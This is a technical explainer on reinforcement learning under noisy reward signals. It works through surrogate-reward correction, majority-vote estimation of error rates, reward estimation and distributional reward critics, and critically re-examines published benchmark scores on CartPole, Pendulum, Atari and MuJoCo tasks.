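Someone who knows how often each kind of reward error occurs can replace each observed reward with a number whose average equals the true reward. Wang and colleagues call this number a surrogate reward. They adapted the idea from *Learning with noisy labels* (2013), in which Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues train a classifier on examples whose yes-or-no labels are sometimes wrong. Their method changes the loss, which measures how badly the classifier predicts a label. It replaces the loss on each noisy label with a weighted mix of the losses on both labels, and picks the weights so that the average equals the loss on the correct label. Wang and colleagues apply the same weighting to rewards.

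### Correcting a reward with two levels

Let $x$ be the surrogate for a high reading and $y$ the surrogate for a low one. A true high reward produces a high reading with probability $1-e_+$, and a true low reward produces one with probability $e_-$. For both averages to be right,

$$(1-e_+)\,x + e_+\,y = r_+, \qquad e_-\,x + (1-e_-)\,y = r_-$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $(1-e_+-e_-)(x-y) = r_+-r_-$. Errors shrink the average gap by the factor $1-e_+-e_-$, so the surrogates have to lie further apart by the same factor. Solving for each of them gives

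$$x = \frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad y = \frac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

A grader should give 1 for good work and 0 for bad work, but it fails 30% of the good work and passes 10% of the bad. The correction changes a pass to $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ and a fail to $-0.1/0.6 \approx -0.167$. Good work then earns $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.167 = 1$ on average, and bad work earns $0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.9 \times 0.167 = 0$. The correction gives the true reward only on average, because a single piece of good work still earns either 1.5 or −0.167.

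With two levels, the surrogate is just a shifted and rescaled copy of the reading. If the average reading is $ar+b$, then

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - b}{a}$$

The correction increases the scatter by the same factor as the gap between the two rewards, so they are no easier to tell apart. If episodes have a fixed length and $a$ is positive, the best policy under the noisy rewards is already the best under the true rewards. The correction matters when $a$ is negative, because dividing by $a$ restores the correct order of the rewards. It also matters when episodes can end early, because subtracting $b$ removes the false bonus or penalty that the noise adds to every step.

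The corrected rewards keep the right order even when the estimated error rates are fairly far off, unless the estimates put $e_+ + e_-$ on the wrong side of 1. The constant added to the rewards is much more sensitive to estimation error. If the grader passes 11% of bad work instead of the assumed 10%, each bad step earns $0.01/0.6 \approx 0.017$ on average instead of 0. In a game where a good player scores 1 point every 50 steps, scoring is worth 0.02 per step, so this one-point error creates a false bonus for staying alive that is nearly as large.

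### More than two levels

With $M$ levels there are $M$ equations, one for each true reward. Each requires the surrogates, weighted by a row of the confusion matrix, to average to that row's true reward. In matrix form this is $\mathbf R = C\hat{\mathbf R}$, and therefore

$$\hat{\mathbf R} = C^{-1}\mathbf R$$

Unlike shifting and rescaling, this correction can restore the correct ranking of policies. In the earlier example, the sensor reads a true 2 as 0 in 30% of cases and makes no other errors. The correction leaves readings of 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces a reading of 2 with $2/0.7 \approx 2.86$. The policy that earned 2 on two steps out of three had an observed average of 0.93, so it looked worse than a steady 1. With the surrogate rewards, its average is 1.33, the true value, and it again ranks higher.

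If errors always turn a reward of 2 into 0, 1 into 2 and 0 into 1, and the error rate is 40%, the surrogate rewards for readings of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.29, −0.43 and 3.14. The surrogate for 0 is higher than the surrogate for 1 because some readings of 0 have a true reward of 2.

Dividing a continuous reward into narrower bands loses less detail, but it makes the confusion matrix harder to estimate because $M$ bands require $M^2$ entries.

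The method requires the matrix of error rates to be invertible. If two true rewards produce the same distribution of readings, any values that replace those readings will have the same average under both rewards. With two reward levels, this happens when $e_+ + e_- = 1$. Wang and colleagues extend their method to errors that depend on the state by giving each state its own matrix, but each of these matrices must also be invertible. For example, the house robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower whatever the true reward, so both rows of that state's matrix are the same and it has no inverse.

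### What the theorems guarantee, and at what cost

The proof by Wang and colleagues that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the optimal Q-function assumes a finite task, a known and invertible $C$, and learning rates that satisfy

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

A learning rate of $1/t$ meets both conditions. The agent also has to keep trying every action in every state, as in other results of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover DQN or DDPG, which estimate values with networks and usually keep their learning rates constant.

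The price of removing bias is variance. For true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, their bound is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \le \mathrm{Var}(\hat r) \le \frac{M^2}{\det(C)^2}\,R_{\max}^2$$

where $\det(C)$ is the determinant, a single number that is 0 when the matrix has no inverse. They also bound the data required by a version of Q-learning that can query a simulator for any state and action. To get within $\epsilon$ of the optimal value with probability $1-\delta$ over $T$ rounds, it needs at most on the order of

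$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,T}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\det(C)^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,T}{\delta}$$

queries, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The noise enters through $1/\det(C)^2$, which looks alarming for large matrices. The table compares it with the factor by which the correction really multiplies the variance of the readings.

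| Channel | $1/\det(C)^2$ | Growth in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, $e_+ = 0.3$, $e_- = 0.1$ | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 17 levels, even scatter, $\omega = 0.3$ | about 216,000 | 2.2 |
| 17 levels, mirror, $\omega = 0.3$ | about 2.3 million | 6.3 |
| 17 levels, even scatter, $\omega = 0.9$ | about $3 \times 10^{43}$ | 522 |

The determinant of $C$ is a product of 17 factors. With evenly scattered errors, one of them is 1 and the other sixteen equal the slope $a$, which is 0.68 at $\omega = 0.3$. Their product is tiny, but the correction divides each reading by $a$ only once. A large $1/\det(C)^2$ is therefore no reason to avoid the method, and the growth in variance is a better guide to whether to use it.

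Even the factor of 2.8 can overstate the noise's effect on the number of queries required. The proof needs enough queries to estimate both the rewards and the transition probabilities. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the transition probabilities need more queries than the rewards unless $M^2/\det(C)^2$ exceeds 10,000. In the two-level example this ratio is about 11, so the noise does not increase the number of queries the proof requires.

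Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the surrogate with the raw reading to limit the variance. With two reward levels this achieves little, because the mixture is also a shifted and rescaled copy of the reading. In the grader example, a half-and-half mix reduces the average gap from 1 to 0.8 and the scatter for good work from 0.76 to 0.61, so their ratio stays the same. Wang and colleagues used the full correction in their experiments.

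### Estimating the error rates by majority vote

In practice, the agent is not given a confusion matrix. If the matrix is known, the correction is simple algebra. According to a December 2022 blog summary of the paper, reviewers questioned the correction's significance for that reason and asked how the method would learn the matrix.

Wang and colleagues estimate it during training. The algorithm stores the readings for each combination of state and action, and takes the most frequent reading as the true reward:

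$$\bar r(s,a) = \arg\max_{R_i}\; \#[\tilde r(s,a) = R_i]$$

It then pools all the pairs with the same winning level $R_i$ and counts how often their readings were $R_j$:

$$\tilde c_{i,j} = \frac{\sum_{(s,a)} \#[\tilde r(s,a) = R_j \mid \bar r(s,a) = R_i]}{\sum_{(s,a)} \#[\bar r(s,a) = R_i]}$$

If one pair has readings of 1, 1, 0, 1 and another has 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the majority vote estimates a true reward of 1 for both. Two of the ten readings are 0, so the estimate of $e_+$ is 0.2. The algorithm starts with the identity matrix, which applies no correction, and updates its estimate as readings come in.

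Estimating the error rates by vote works only if the true reward is deterministic. A slot machine that pays 1 on 70% of pulls and 0 on the rest, with a perfect sensor, gives the same readings as a machine that always pays 1 but whose sensor misses 30% of payouts. Under the vote, the zeros count as sensor errors in both cases, so the correction wrongly raises the first machine's average from 0.7 to 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two cases are impossible to tell apart, and restrict the estimation step to deterministic rewards.

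The vote also requires repeated visits to each pair. With five readings per pair and a flip rate of 0.3, it gives the wrong level for 16% of pairs. The estimated error rate is also too low, because the vote selects the level that matches the most readings. Only about 25% of readings differ from the selected level, although 30% are wrong.

An agent with continuous states almost never visits the same state twice, so the experiments group similar states. CartPole has 80 groups. With two actions and 10,000 training steps, each pair of group and action gets about 62 readings if the visits are evenly spread. Pendulum has 16,000 groups. In the Atari games, where a state is a set of screen images, 32 adjacent images count as one state, and the algorithm stores only the latest 1,000 of these states. It re-estimates the matrix every 100 steps.

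A short memory is an advantage if the error rates drift. In a small test task whose error rates changed three times during training, the estimates followed the changes, although none of the rates exceeded 0.3.

### When most readings are wrong

The vote works only if the true reward level is still the one observed most often. With 17 levels and evenly spread errors, this holds even at $\omega = 0.7$, but with two levels it fails once $\omega$ exceeds 0.5.

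In CartPole at $\omega = 0.7$, the true reward is always +1 but 70% of readings are −1. With 62 readings per pair, the vote almost always decides that the true reward is −1, and that the sensor sometimes misreads it as +1. Under this estimate a reading of +1 keeps its value and a reading of −1 becomes −1.86. The average corrected reward is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1.86) = -1$$

per step, compared with −0.4 before the correction. An agent that was already better off dropping the pole now has a stronger reason to do so.

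More data can't distinguish a true reward of +1 with 70% errors from a true reward of −1 with 30% errors, because both produce the same distribution of readings. This is an identifiability problem, and resolving it requires information from outside the observations.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless report high scores at this noise rate. Each cell in the table gives the CartPole scores without correction, with known error rates and with estimated error rates, in that order. The maximum score is 200.

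| Algorithm | $\omega = 0.1$ | $\omega = 0.3$ | $\omega = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 187 → 200 / 200 | 173 → 175 / 187 | 17 → 186 / 189 |
| Dueling DQN | 188 → 181 / 186 | 169 → 199 / 200 | 12 → 195 / 191 |
| Q-learning | 170 → 166 / 182 | 135 → 149 / 161 | 57 → 178 / 172 |
| SARSA | 165 → 174 / 172 | 144 → 152 / 160 | 13 → 151 / 174 |
| Cross-entropy method | 98 → 109 / 99 | 29 → 86 / 82 | 19 → 87 / 83 |

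When the error rates are known, the recovery at $\omega = 0.7$ is what the theory predicts. The correction makes balancing the pole the best policy again, and DQN's score rises from 17 steps to 186. The score of 189 with estimated rates is unexpected, because the published voting rule should have made DQN drop the pole even more readily.

The paper also plots estimated error rates that follow the true ones up to 0.9. A majority vote between two levels can't produce estimates above 0.5, because it always counts the less frequent reading as the error. So these runs must have used additional information, most likely that CartPole's true reward is always +1, which could enter as an explicit rule or a default label.

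The instructions for the released code, *RL with Perturbed Rewards*, don't show whether the "estimated" run uses the error rate it is given to correct the rewards. The uncorrected run takes the same argument, because the program needs it to generate the noise. The estimated scores at an error rate of 0.7 are therefore good evidence for the correction formula, but they don't provide evidence that an agent can discover from noisy rewards alone that most of them are wrong.

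In CartPole, a true −1 never occurs, so the data cannot determine $e_-$, and any value gives surrogates with the right average. At $\omega = 0.3$, assuming $e_- = 0$ gives surrogates of 1.86 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1.3, while assuming $e_- = 0.3$ gives 2.5 and −2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Two careful implementations of the method may therefore perform differently on this task. Anyone who knew that the true reward never changes could remove the noise entirely by replacing every reading with +1.

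*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) instead treats noisy rewards as information from a "peer agent" and scores a policy by its correlated agreement with that information.

### How large were the original gains?

The gains on CartPole are modest at $\omega = 0.1$ and 0.3. DQN with known rates gains 13 points at $\omega = 0.1$ and 2 at $\omega = 0.3$, while Q-learning and dueling DQN lose a few points at $\omega = 0.1$. Estimated rates often do better than known ones, but with three runs per setting these differences could easily be due to chance.

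On Pendulum, DDPG's average reward per step improves with known error rates from −1.03 to −0.87 at $\omega = 0.1$ and from −1.23 to −1.03 at $\omega = 0.3$. Estimated rates give −0.90 and −1.05, respectively. With known rates, NAF improves far more, from −4.48 to −0.89 at $\omega = 0.1$, from −4.52 to −1.15 at $\omega = 0.3$ and from −7.35 to −2.26 at $\omega = 0.7$.

A further test on CartPole separates the effects of bias and variance in the rewards. Wang and colleagues smoothed the rewards with a running average of 100 readings, either instead of the correction or on top of it. At $\omega = 0.7$, DQN scored 16 with smoothing alone, 189 with the correction alone and 196 with both. Smoothing reduces the variance of the rewards but does not remove their bias.

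The best-known result is for PPO on five Atari games. The paper's abstract reports that correction with estimated error rates improved the average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. The cells below again give the score without correction, then with known rates, then with estimated rates.

| Game | $\omega = 0.1$ | $\omega = 0.3$ | $\omega = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 → 1,737 / 2,844 | 538 → 1,669 / 1,543 | 495 → 1,806 / 1,618 |
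| Carnival | 1,239 → 3,967 / 5,515 | 920 → 4,220 / 4,094 | 380 → 4,089 / 4,529 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 → 7,586 / 5,669 | 2,600 → 4,172 / 2,589 | 127 → 4,970 / 2,792 |
| MsPacman | 1,709 → 2,547 / 2,295 | 1,110 → 1,470 / 1,591 | 492 → 1,448 / 1,917 |
| Seaquest | 849 → 1,611 / 2,334 | 409 → 728 / 262 | 0 → 493 / 329 |
| Sum | 10,242 → 17,448 / 18,656 | 5,577 → 12,258 / 10,080 | 1,494 → 12,806 / 11,185 |

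The percentages come from adding up the paper's raw scores for all five games. The sums reproduce the reported 80.8% at $\omega = 0.3$, but at $\omega = 0.1$ they give 82.2%, while the paper reports 84.6%.

Adding raw scores is a poor way to combine games because each game scores on its own scale. Carnival accounts for 51% of the total gain at $\omega = 0.1$ and 70% at 0.3. Without it, the improvements shrink to 46% and 29%. At $\omega = 0.3$ with estimated rates, Seaquest's score falls by 36% and Phoenix's doesn't improve. Alien's score falls slightly at $\omega = 0.1$ with known rates.

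Still, when the error rates are known, the method improves 14 of the 15 scores, often severalfold. Even with few runs, chance is unlikely to explain all of these gains.

It is less clear why the estimated correction should help at $\omega = 0.1$, where the noise is mild enough that scoring still earns more than not scoring. It could help by removing the constant $b$, which under symmetric flips is a false bonus of 0.1 per step for staying alive. If the agent scores on one step in 50, the correction would probably treat every group of 32 images as having a true reward of 0, but it would still turn readings of 0 into −0.13 and leave readings of 1 alone. A step without a score would then earn about −0.02 on average instead of 0.1, and a scoring step 0.89. The correction could therefore remove most of the false bonus without identifying any step on which the agent scored. If so, a simpler method,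 such as subtracting the average reward, might work as well.

At $\omega = 0.7$ with symmetric flips, the same vote would treat every group as having a true reward of 1, and the agent would still earn more by not scoring. The high scores with estimated rates there raise the same question as DQN's 189 on CartPole. (The Atari experiments also included asymmetric noise, so the case is less clear-cut.)

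### The 2025 re-test

Chen and colleagues retested the method as a baseline for their own, with 50 runs per setting. The method used either the true confusion matrix or its own estimate of it. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Task and $\omega$ | No correction | Estimated matrix | True matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN on CartPole, 0.1 | 394 ± 26 | 340 ± 26 | 264 ± 26 |
| 0.2 | 313 ± 24 | 364 ± 24 | 382 ± 11 |
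| 0.3 | 278 ± 26 | 324 ± 28 | 352 ± 26 |
| 0.4 | 252 ± 24 | 252 ± 28 | 228 ± 26 |
| DDPG on Pendulum, 0.3 | −157 ± 4 | −154 ± 3 | −147 ± 3 |
| 0.5 | −166 ± 8 | −168 ± 11 | −188 ± 17 |
| 0.7 | −323 ± 34 | −348 ± 37 | −291 ± 32 |
| 0.9 | −786 ± 63 | −943 ± 53 | −1,192 ± 44 |

The estimated matrix never clearly improves performance. Its best result, a gain of 51 points for DQN at $\omega = 0.2$, is 1.5 standard errors. The true matrix helps DQN at 0.2 and 0.3 and helps DDPG slightly at 0.3, but it lowers DQN's score by 130 points at $\omega = 0.1$, where there is little noise to correct.

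These results contradict the 2020 ones less than they seem to. The large gains on CartPole came at $\omega = 0.7$, where the noise had reversed the best policy, and Chen and colleagues tested only up to 0.4. Below 0.5, the original gains for DQN were small too. However, the re-test does undermine the idea that correcting the reward is a safe default when the noise is mild.

The size of the surrogates may explain the result for Pendulum at $\omega = 0.9$. If errors are spread evenly, the slope is 0.04 and the exact inverse multiplies every difference between readings by about 23. Rewards that should lie between −16 and 0 become surrogates between −191 and 175. The surrogates are correct on average, but DDPG's critic has to estimate those averages from 150,000 steps of data. An estimated matrix that understates the errors has an inverse that amplifies differences less, which may be why it did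 less damage than the true matrix.

Chen and colleagues could test only the true matrix on the four simulated robot tasks, because these have too many states and actions for the voting step. The table shows PPO's score without and with the correction, for 10 reward intervals.

| $\omega$ | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,710 → 2,645 | 2,522 → 2,196 | 2,030 → 1,935 | −17.0 → −16.1 |
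| 0.3 | 2,623 → 2,823 | 1,803 → 1,522 | 1,987 → 1,472 | −33.4 → −18.8 |
| 0.5 | 2,188 → 2,632 | 948 → 763 | 1,464 → 884 | −42.4 → −19.0 |
| 0.7 | 1,448 → 2,338 | 102 → 134 | 1,011 → 409 | −73.8 → −27.1 |

Including the runs with 6 and 16 intervals, the correction raised PPO's average in 11 of 12 settings in Reacher, 8 in Hopper, 4 in HalfCheetah and none in Walker2d. At $\omega = 0.7$, corrected PPO scored a surprisingly low 409 in Walker2d, even though the correction used the exact error rates. That is less than half of what the walker would get for standing still, so it probably falls over early in most episodes.

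Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is a hyperparameter that rescales the surrogate rewards. Its best value depends on the task and the noise rate, and tuning it requires the true rewards. They set it to 1 for the robot tasks and kept the original values for CartPole and Pendulum. Scale can matter, since with ten reward levels and evenly scattered errors at $\omega = 0.7$, the surrogates are 4.5 times as spread out as the readings. If PPO normalises its advantages, though, most of this scaling cancels out of the policy update, and the harm would have to come through the value network.

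The scores suggest that losing detail inside each interval is also a cause, though the re-test doesn't discuss it. The noise channel preserves a reward's position within its interval, but the surrogate method gives every reading in an interval the same value. HalfCheetah at $\omega = 0.1$ is a good test of this effect because the inverse is mild there. With 6, 10 and 16 intervals, corrected PPO scores 1,645, 2,196 and 2,379, while plain PPO scores 2,535, 2,522 and 2,391. The gap almost disappears as the intervals get narrower. Walker2d and Reacher follow the same pattern at that noise rate. Coarse intervals can't fully explain the low scores, since corrected PPO does badly on Walker2d at high noise rates even with 16 intervals.

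Chen and colleagues' other explanation is that the surrogate depends only on the current reading, not on the state or action. In CartPole, a reading of −1 always becomes the same negative number, even if 50 of the previous 60 readings for that state and action were +1. The voting step has already collected those readings. If rewards are deterministic and the noise is mode-preserving, the winning level $\bar r(s,a)$ estimates the true reward with almost no noise once there are enough readings. But the algorithm uses the winning level only to estimate the matrix, and then gives the agent a surrogate that is noisier than the original reading.

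## Can a learned model of the reward remove the noise?

The voting step of Wang and colleagues needs repeated reward readings for the same state and action, so someone has to group similar states by hand. A neural network called a reward critic can do this pooling itself. It learns to predict the reward from the transition $(s, a, s')$, and the agent learns from the prediction instead of the reading. The noise it can remove depends on whether it predicts the average reading or the most common one.

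### Predicting the average reading

Romoff and colleagues proposed the simpler version in 2018 and called it reward estimation. A separate network $\hat R$ learns to minimise the squared error

$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde r - \hat R(s,a,s'))^2\big]$$

and its output replaces the reading in the value network's target, which becomes $\hat R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')$.

In a small task, the reward critic's best prediction for a transition is the mean of all the rewards observed for it, so independent errors largely average out. The value network also averages its targets, but values change whenever the policy does. The reward for a given transition doesn't depend on the policy, so the reward critic can keep using what it learned under older policies.

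Averaging can make the target noisier if a reward and the value of the next state vary in opposite directions. Suppose a step's reward is 0 or −2 at random, and the lower reward always leads to a state worth 2 more. These differences cancel in the target, but a critic that predicts the average reward of −1 removes the variation in the reward and leaves the variation in the next state's value. Sensor noise has no such link to the next state, so this rarely matters here.

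Reward estimation can't remove bias, because a model that minimizes squared error predicts $\mathbb E[\tilde r \mid s,a,s']$, the average that Q-learning would converge to anyway. In CartPole with 70% of rewards flipped, dropping the pole therefore still looks like the best policy.

### The 2018 experiments

Romoff and colleagues trained PPO on four robot tasks for a million steps, with ten seeds per setting. The table shows the average returns near the end of training.

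| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rewards, plain PPO | 1,392 | 1,855 | 2,341 | −6.5 |
| Clean rewards, reward estimation | 1,245 | 1,832 | 2,456 | −7.1 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.4$, plain PPO | −131 | 844 | 400 | −29.1 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.4$, reward estimation | 563 | 1,580 | 1,000 | −25.7 |
| 40% replaced by draws from −1 to 1, plain PPO | −432 | 560 | 287 | −38.0 |
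| 40% replaced by draws from −1 to 1, reward estimation | 368 | 1,578 | 431 | −35.7 |

The method helps in every noisy row, though only slightly in Reacher. A second baseline trained PPO's value network to predict rewards as an extra task but did not use the predictions. This baseline scored −150 in HalfCheetah at $\sigma = 0.4$, so the benefit comes from replacing the observed rewards rather than from learning to predict them.

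The paper's summary figure, an average gain of 557% with 40% of rewards replaced, is misleading. The paper divides each gain by the difference between the scores of the best baseline and a random policy. In HalfCheetah, the best baseline scored −305 and a random policy scored −272, so a gain of 673 points became 2,044%.

On Atari games, the researchers added the critic to A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, and ran each setting three times. In Breakout at $\sigma = 0.4$, A2C scored 7 without reward estimation and 210 with it, compared with 252 for clean rewards. In Pong at the same noise level, both versions lost almost every point.

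These PPO scores seem to contradict the later ones. Plain PPO fails in HalfCheetah at $\sigma = 0.4$ here, yet it scored 2,453 at $\sigma = 2$ in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, probably because the rewards were on different scales. In another test, Romoff and colleagues replaced 60% of HalfCheetah's rewards with 0 and measured a mean squared error of 0.003, which implies a typical reward of about 0.07 per step. A return of around 1,400 over 1,000 steps requires 1.4 per step, about twenty times as much, so their software must have shrunk the rewards before adding the noise, as many PPO implementations do. On the original scale, $\sigma = 0.4$ is about 8, four times Chen and colleagues' highest noise level.

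In HalfCheetah at $\sigma = 0.4$, the critic reduced the mean squared error of the rewards from 0.160 to 0.006. With rewards on this scale, always predicting 0 would have given an error of about 0.005 or less. The critic's predictions must still have contained useful information, since the agent learned from them. Perhaps they had the wrong offset or scale, which would increase the measured error without misleading the agent much.

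Chen and colleagues retested reward estimation with noise that moves rewards between intervals and found that it performed about as well as plain PPO on average, but results differed greatly between tasks. Across 12 combinations of noise rate and number of intervals, reward estimation beat plain PPO on all 12 in Walker2d, 10 in HalfCheetah, 2 in Hopper and none in Reacher. In Reacher, it often increased the penalty by more than half. One possible cause is that errors in a learned prediction are similar for similar transitions, so, unlike fresh noise, they don't cancel when PPO averages over a batch.

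### Predicting the most common reading

The distributional reward critic of Chen and colleagues predicts how often each reading occurs. It assumes the generalised confusion matrix, in which the channel shifts a reward by whole intervals of length $\ell$. The method has three steps:

1. Give each reading the number of its interval, $\tilde y = \lfloor (\tilde r - r_{\min})/\ell \rfloor$.
2. Train a classifier to predict the probability of each $\tilde y$ from $(s,a,s')$, and let $\hat y$ be the most likely interval.
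3. Shift the reading back by the difference between the two:

$$\hat r = \tilde r + \ell\,(\hat y - \tilde y)$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 4, with four intervals of length 1. Action A has a true reward of 3.2, and the channel moves it down three intervals 40% of the time, to 0.2. Action B has a true reward of 2.5, and the channel moves it up one interval 20% of the time, to 3.5. The averages are

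$$0.6 \times 3.2 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 2.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 2.5 + 0.2 \times 3.5 = 2.7$$

so reward estimation prefers B. The most common interval is 3 for A and 2 for B, both correct. A reading of 0.2 for A becomes $0.2 + (3-0) = 3.2$, and a reading of 3.5 for B becomes $3.5 + (2-3) = 2.5$. Every corrected reward now equals the true one, and A ranks first.

This correction also preserves a reward's position within its interval, which the surrogate method discards. But when the wrong interval is the most common among the readings of A, every corrected reward is 3 too low. This happens about a quarter of the time with 11 readings and about 2% of the time with 101.

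*The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024), an earlier version of the work, proves that a sufficiently flexible classifier learns the true row of $C$ as the number of readings of each state and action grows without limit. In that limit, the corrected rewards are exact if the noise is mode-preserving and the intervals are known. The agent doesn't invert $C$, so it avoids the huge surrogate rewards that come from inverting nearly uninformative matrices.

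### Rare good rewards and the ordinal loss

The 2024 version trained its critic, a classifier, with the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(\tilde y)$, where $p(\tilde y)$ is the probability that the critic gave to the observed reward interval. This often failed in HalfCheetah. Episodes there always run to the step limit, so most rewards early in training are low and fall in one interval. A critic that predicts this interval for every transition has a low loss. It then lowers the few good rewards to the common level as if they were errors, so the agent does not learn to seek them out, and the critic sees few more of them.

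The 2025 version gives more weight to readings far from the prediction, in a loss called ordinal cross-entropy:

$$\sum_t \Big(1 + \frac{|\hat y_t - \tilde y_t|}{M-1}\Big)\,\big(-\log p_t(\tilde y_t)\big)$$

With $M = 10$ intervals and a prediction of 2, a reading in interval 3 has a weight of 1.11, and a reading in interval 9 has a weight of 1.78. The table compares the two losses, averaged over the same 12 noise settings.

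| Loss | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2,199 | 852 | 1,748 | −12.2 |
| Ordinal cross-entropy | 2,677 | 2,127 | 2,059 | −7.8 |

In HalfCheetah, the critic with plain cross-entropy did worse than no correction, which averages 1,282 over these settings. Changing the loss therefore matters as much as using the most common reading. The size of the gain is somewhat surprising, because readings one interval away from the prediction get only slightly more weight.

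The new loss has a cost that the 2025 paper doesn't discuss. If interval $k$ occurs with frequency $q_k$, plain cross-entropy makes the critic's probabilities settle at $q_k$. The weighted loss makes them settle in proportion to the weight times $q_k$, so an error at the far end of the range counts double. The correct interval $y$ is a stable prediction only if

$$q_y > \Big(1 + \frac{|y-k|}{M-1}\Big)\,q_k \quad\text{for every wrong } k$$

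For action A, the errors in interval 0 count as $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, against 0.6 for the correct readings. The critic would switch to interval 0, the weights would then favour interval 3, and the critic would switch back. With two reward levels, the prediction is stable only for $\omega < 1/3$, although the noise preserves the mode at any rate below 1/2.

### When the intervals are unknown

With a real sensor, the right number of intervals is unknown. If the critic uses the wrong number, it can identify the most common interval and still get the reward wrong. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 3 and noise moves them by 1 or 2, a reading of 2.4 for a true reward of 0.4 should be shifted back by 2. A critic with two intervals of length 1.5 shifts it by 1.5, to 0.9. It doesn't correct a reading of 1.4, because 0.4 and 1.4 fall in the same interval. Six intervals would allow an exact correction,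 but more intervals leave fewer readings in each and make overfitting more likely.

The general distributional reward critic of Chen and colleagues trains several critics at once, each with a different number of intervals, and uses their losses to choose between them. The loss rises with the number of intervals until that number matches the channel's, then levels off. For example, if the channel has four intervals and readings of one transition fall in them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the lowest possible cross-entropy for a critic with four intervals is 0.94. A critic with two intervals merges neighbours into 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the loss to 0.50. With eight intervals, the readings still fall in only four of them, so the loss is again 0.94.

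In each epoch (4,000 steps for PPO), the algorithm goes through the critics in order of size. When the loss rises by more from one critic to the next than it did between the previous pair, the curve has probably already levelled off, so the algorithm votes for the critic just before that point. It gives older votes less weight and uses the critic with the highest total to correct the rewards.

The algorithm also has to estimate the range of rewards from the data. It uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the readings from the last 20 epochs. In HalfCheetah with clean rewards, using all readings since the start of training instead lowered the score from 2,698 to 1,668. Low rewards from early training kept the estimated maximum down as the robot improved.

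This rule could fail when success is rare. If an agent earns 1 on one step in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, both percentiles are 0 and the range has zero width unless noise widens it. None of the robot tasks has such rewards.

### Scores with PPO, DDPG and DQN

The main result of Chen and colleagues covers 48 settings, which combine four robot tasks, three numbers of intervals and four noise rates. A method wins or ties if its score is within 5% of the best. The critic that knows the intervals won or tied in 44 settings, and the best baseline did in 11. The general critic also won or tied in 44, but it was compared only with plain PPO and reward estimation. In the published scores, three of its four losses came at $\omega = 0.1$, all to reward estimation.

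The next table gives PPO's scores with 10 intervals.

| Method and $\omega$ | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward estimation, 0.3 | 2,486 | 2,211 | 2,200 | −55.1 |
| General critic, 0.3 | 2,748 | 2,399 | 2,124 | −12.7 |
| Critic with known intervals, 0.3 | 2,765 | 2,705 | 2,321 | −5.1 |
| Reward estimation, 0.7 | 1,380 | 150 | 1,051 | −126.0 |
| General critic, 0.7 | 2,438 | 1,618 | 1,849 | −40.0 |
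| Critic with known intervals, 0.7 | 2,714 | 1,373 | 1,960 | −11.8 |

In HalfCheetah at $\omega = 0.7$, uncorrected PPO scored 102, while both distributional critics recovered more than half of the clean score. In Reacher at $\omega = 0.3$, the critic with known intervals almost matched the clean score of −4.9.

Removing bias can't be the only reason for these gains, because HalfCheetah and Reacher have fixed-length episodes, and evenly spread errors wouldn't change the best policy there. Taking the most common reading also needs fewer readings than averaging when there are many intervals. With 10 intervals and evenly spread errors at $\omega = 0.7$, the correct interval gets 30% of the readings and each wrong one about 8%. The most common of 100 readings is then correct more than 99% of the time. Telling two neighbouring levels apart by their averages takes about 1,000 readings of each.

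Six intervals are much harder than 16. At $\omega = 0.7$, the critic with known intervals scored −3 in HalfCheetah and 976 in Walker2d with six intervals, no better than standing still, compared with 2,250 and 2,100 with 16. The errors are less evenly spread with fewer intervals, and the stability condition suggests why this matters so much. With six intervals, each wrong interval has 14% of the readings on average, which the loss can double to 28%. The correct interval has only 30%, so a slightly uneven spread is enough to make the prediction wrong.

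For the other two algorithms, the scores are:

| Method | DDPG on Pendulum, $\omega = 0.5$ | 0.7 | 0.9 | DQN on CartPole, $\omega = 0.2$ | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward estimation | −217 | −444 | −862 | 436 | 385 | 285 |
| General critic | −148 | −178 | −600 | – | – | – |
| Critic with known intervals | −154 | −149 | −438 | 455 | 435 | 332 |

DDPG with known intervals loses almost nothing up to $\omega = 0.7$, where its penalty doubles without correction. At each of these Pendulum noise rates, reward estimation does worse than no correction. But it helps DQN considerably on CartPole, where the true reward never changes, so the average is easy to learn.

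The general critic was unnecessary in CartPole, which has two known reward levels. With known intervals, DQN's score drops by about 100 points between $\omega = 0.3$ and 0.4. The stability limit of 1/3 lies between those rates, so the ordinal loss may be responsible. Testing plain cross-entropy at $\omega = 0.4$ would show whether it is.

The extra computation is modest. A PPO run took 26 minutes with neither addition, 30 with either reward estimation or the critic with known intervals, and 34 with the general critic.

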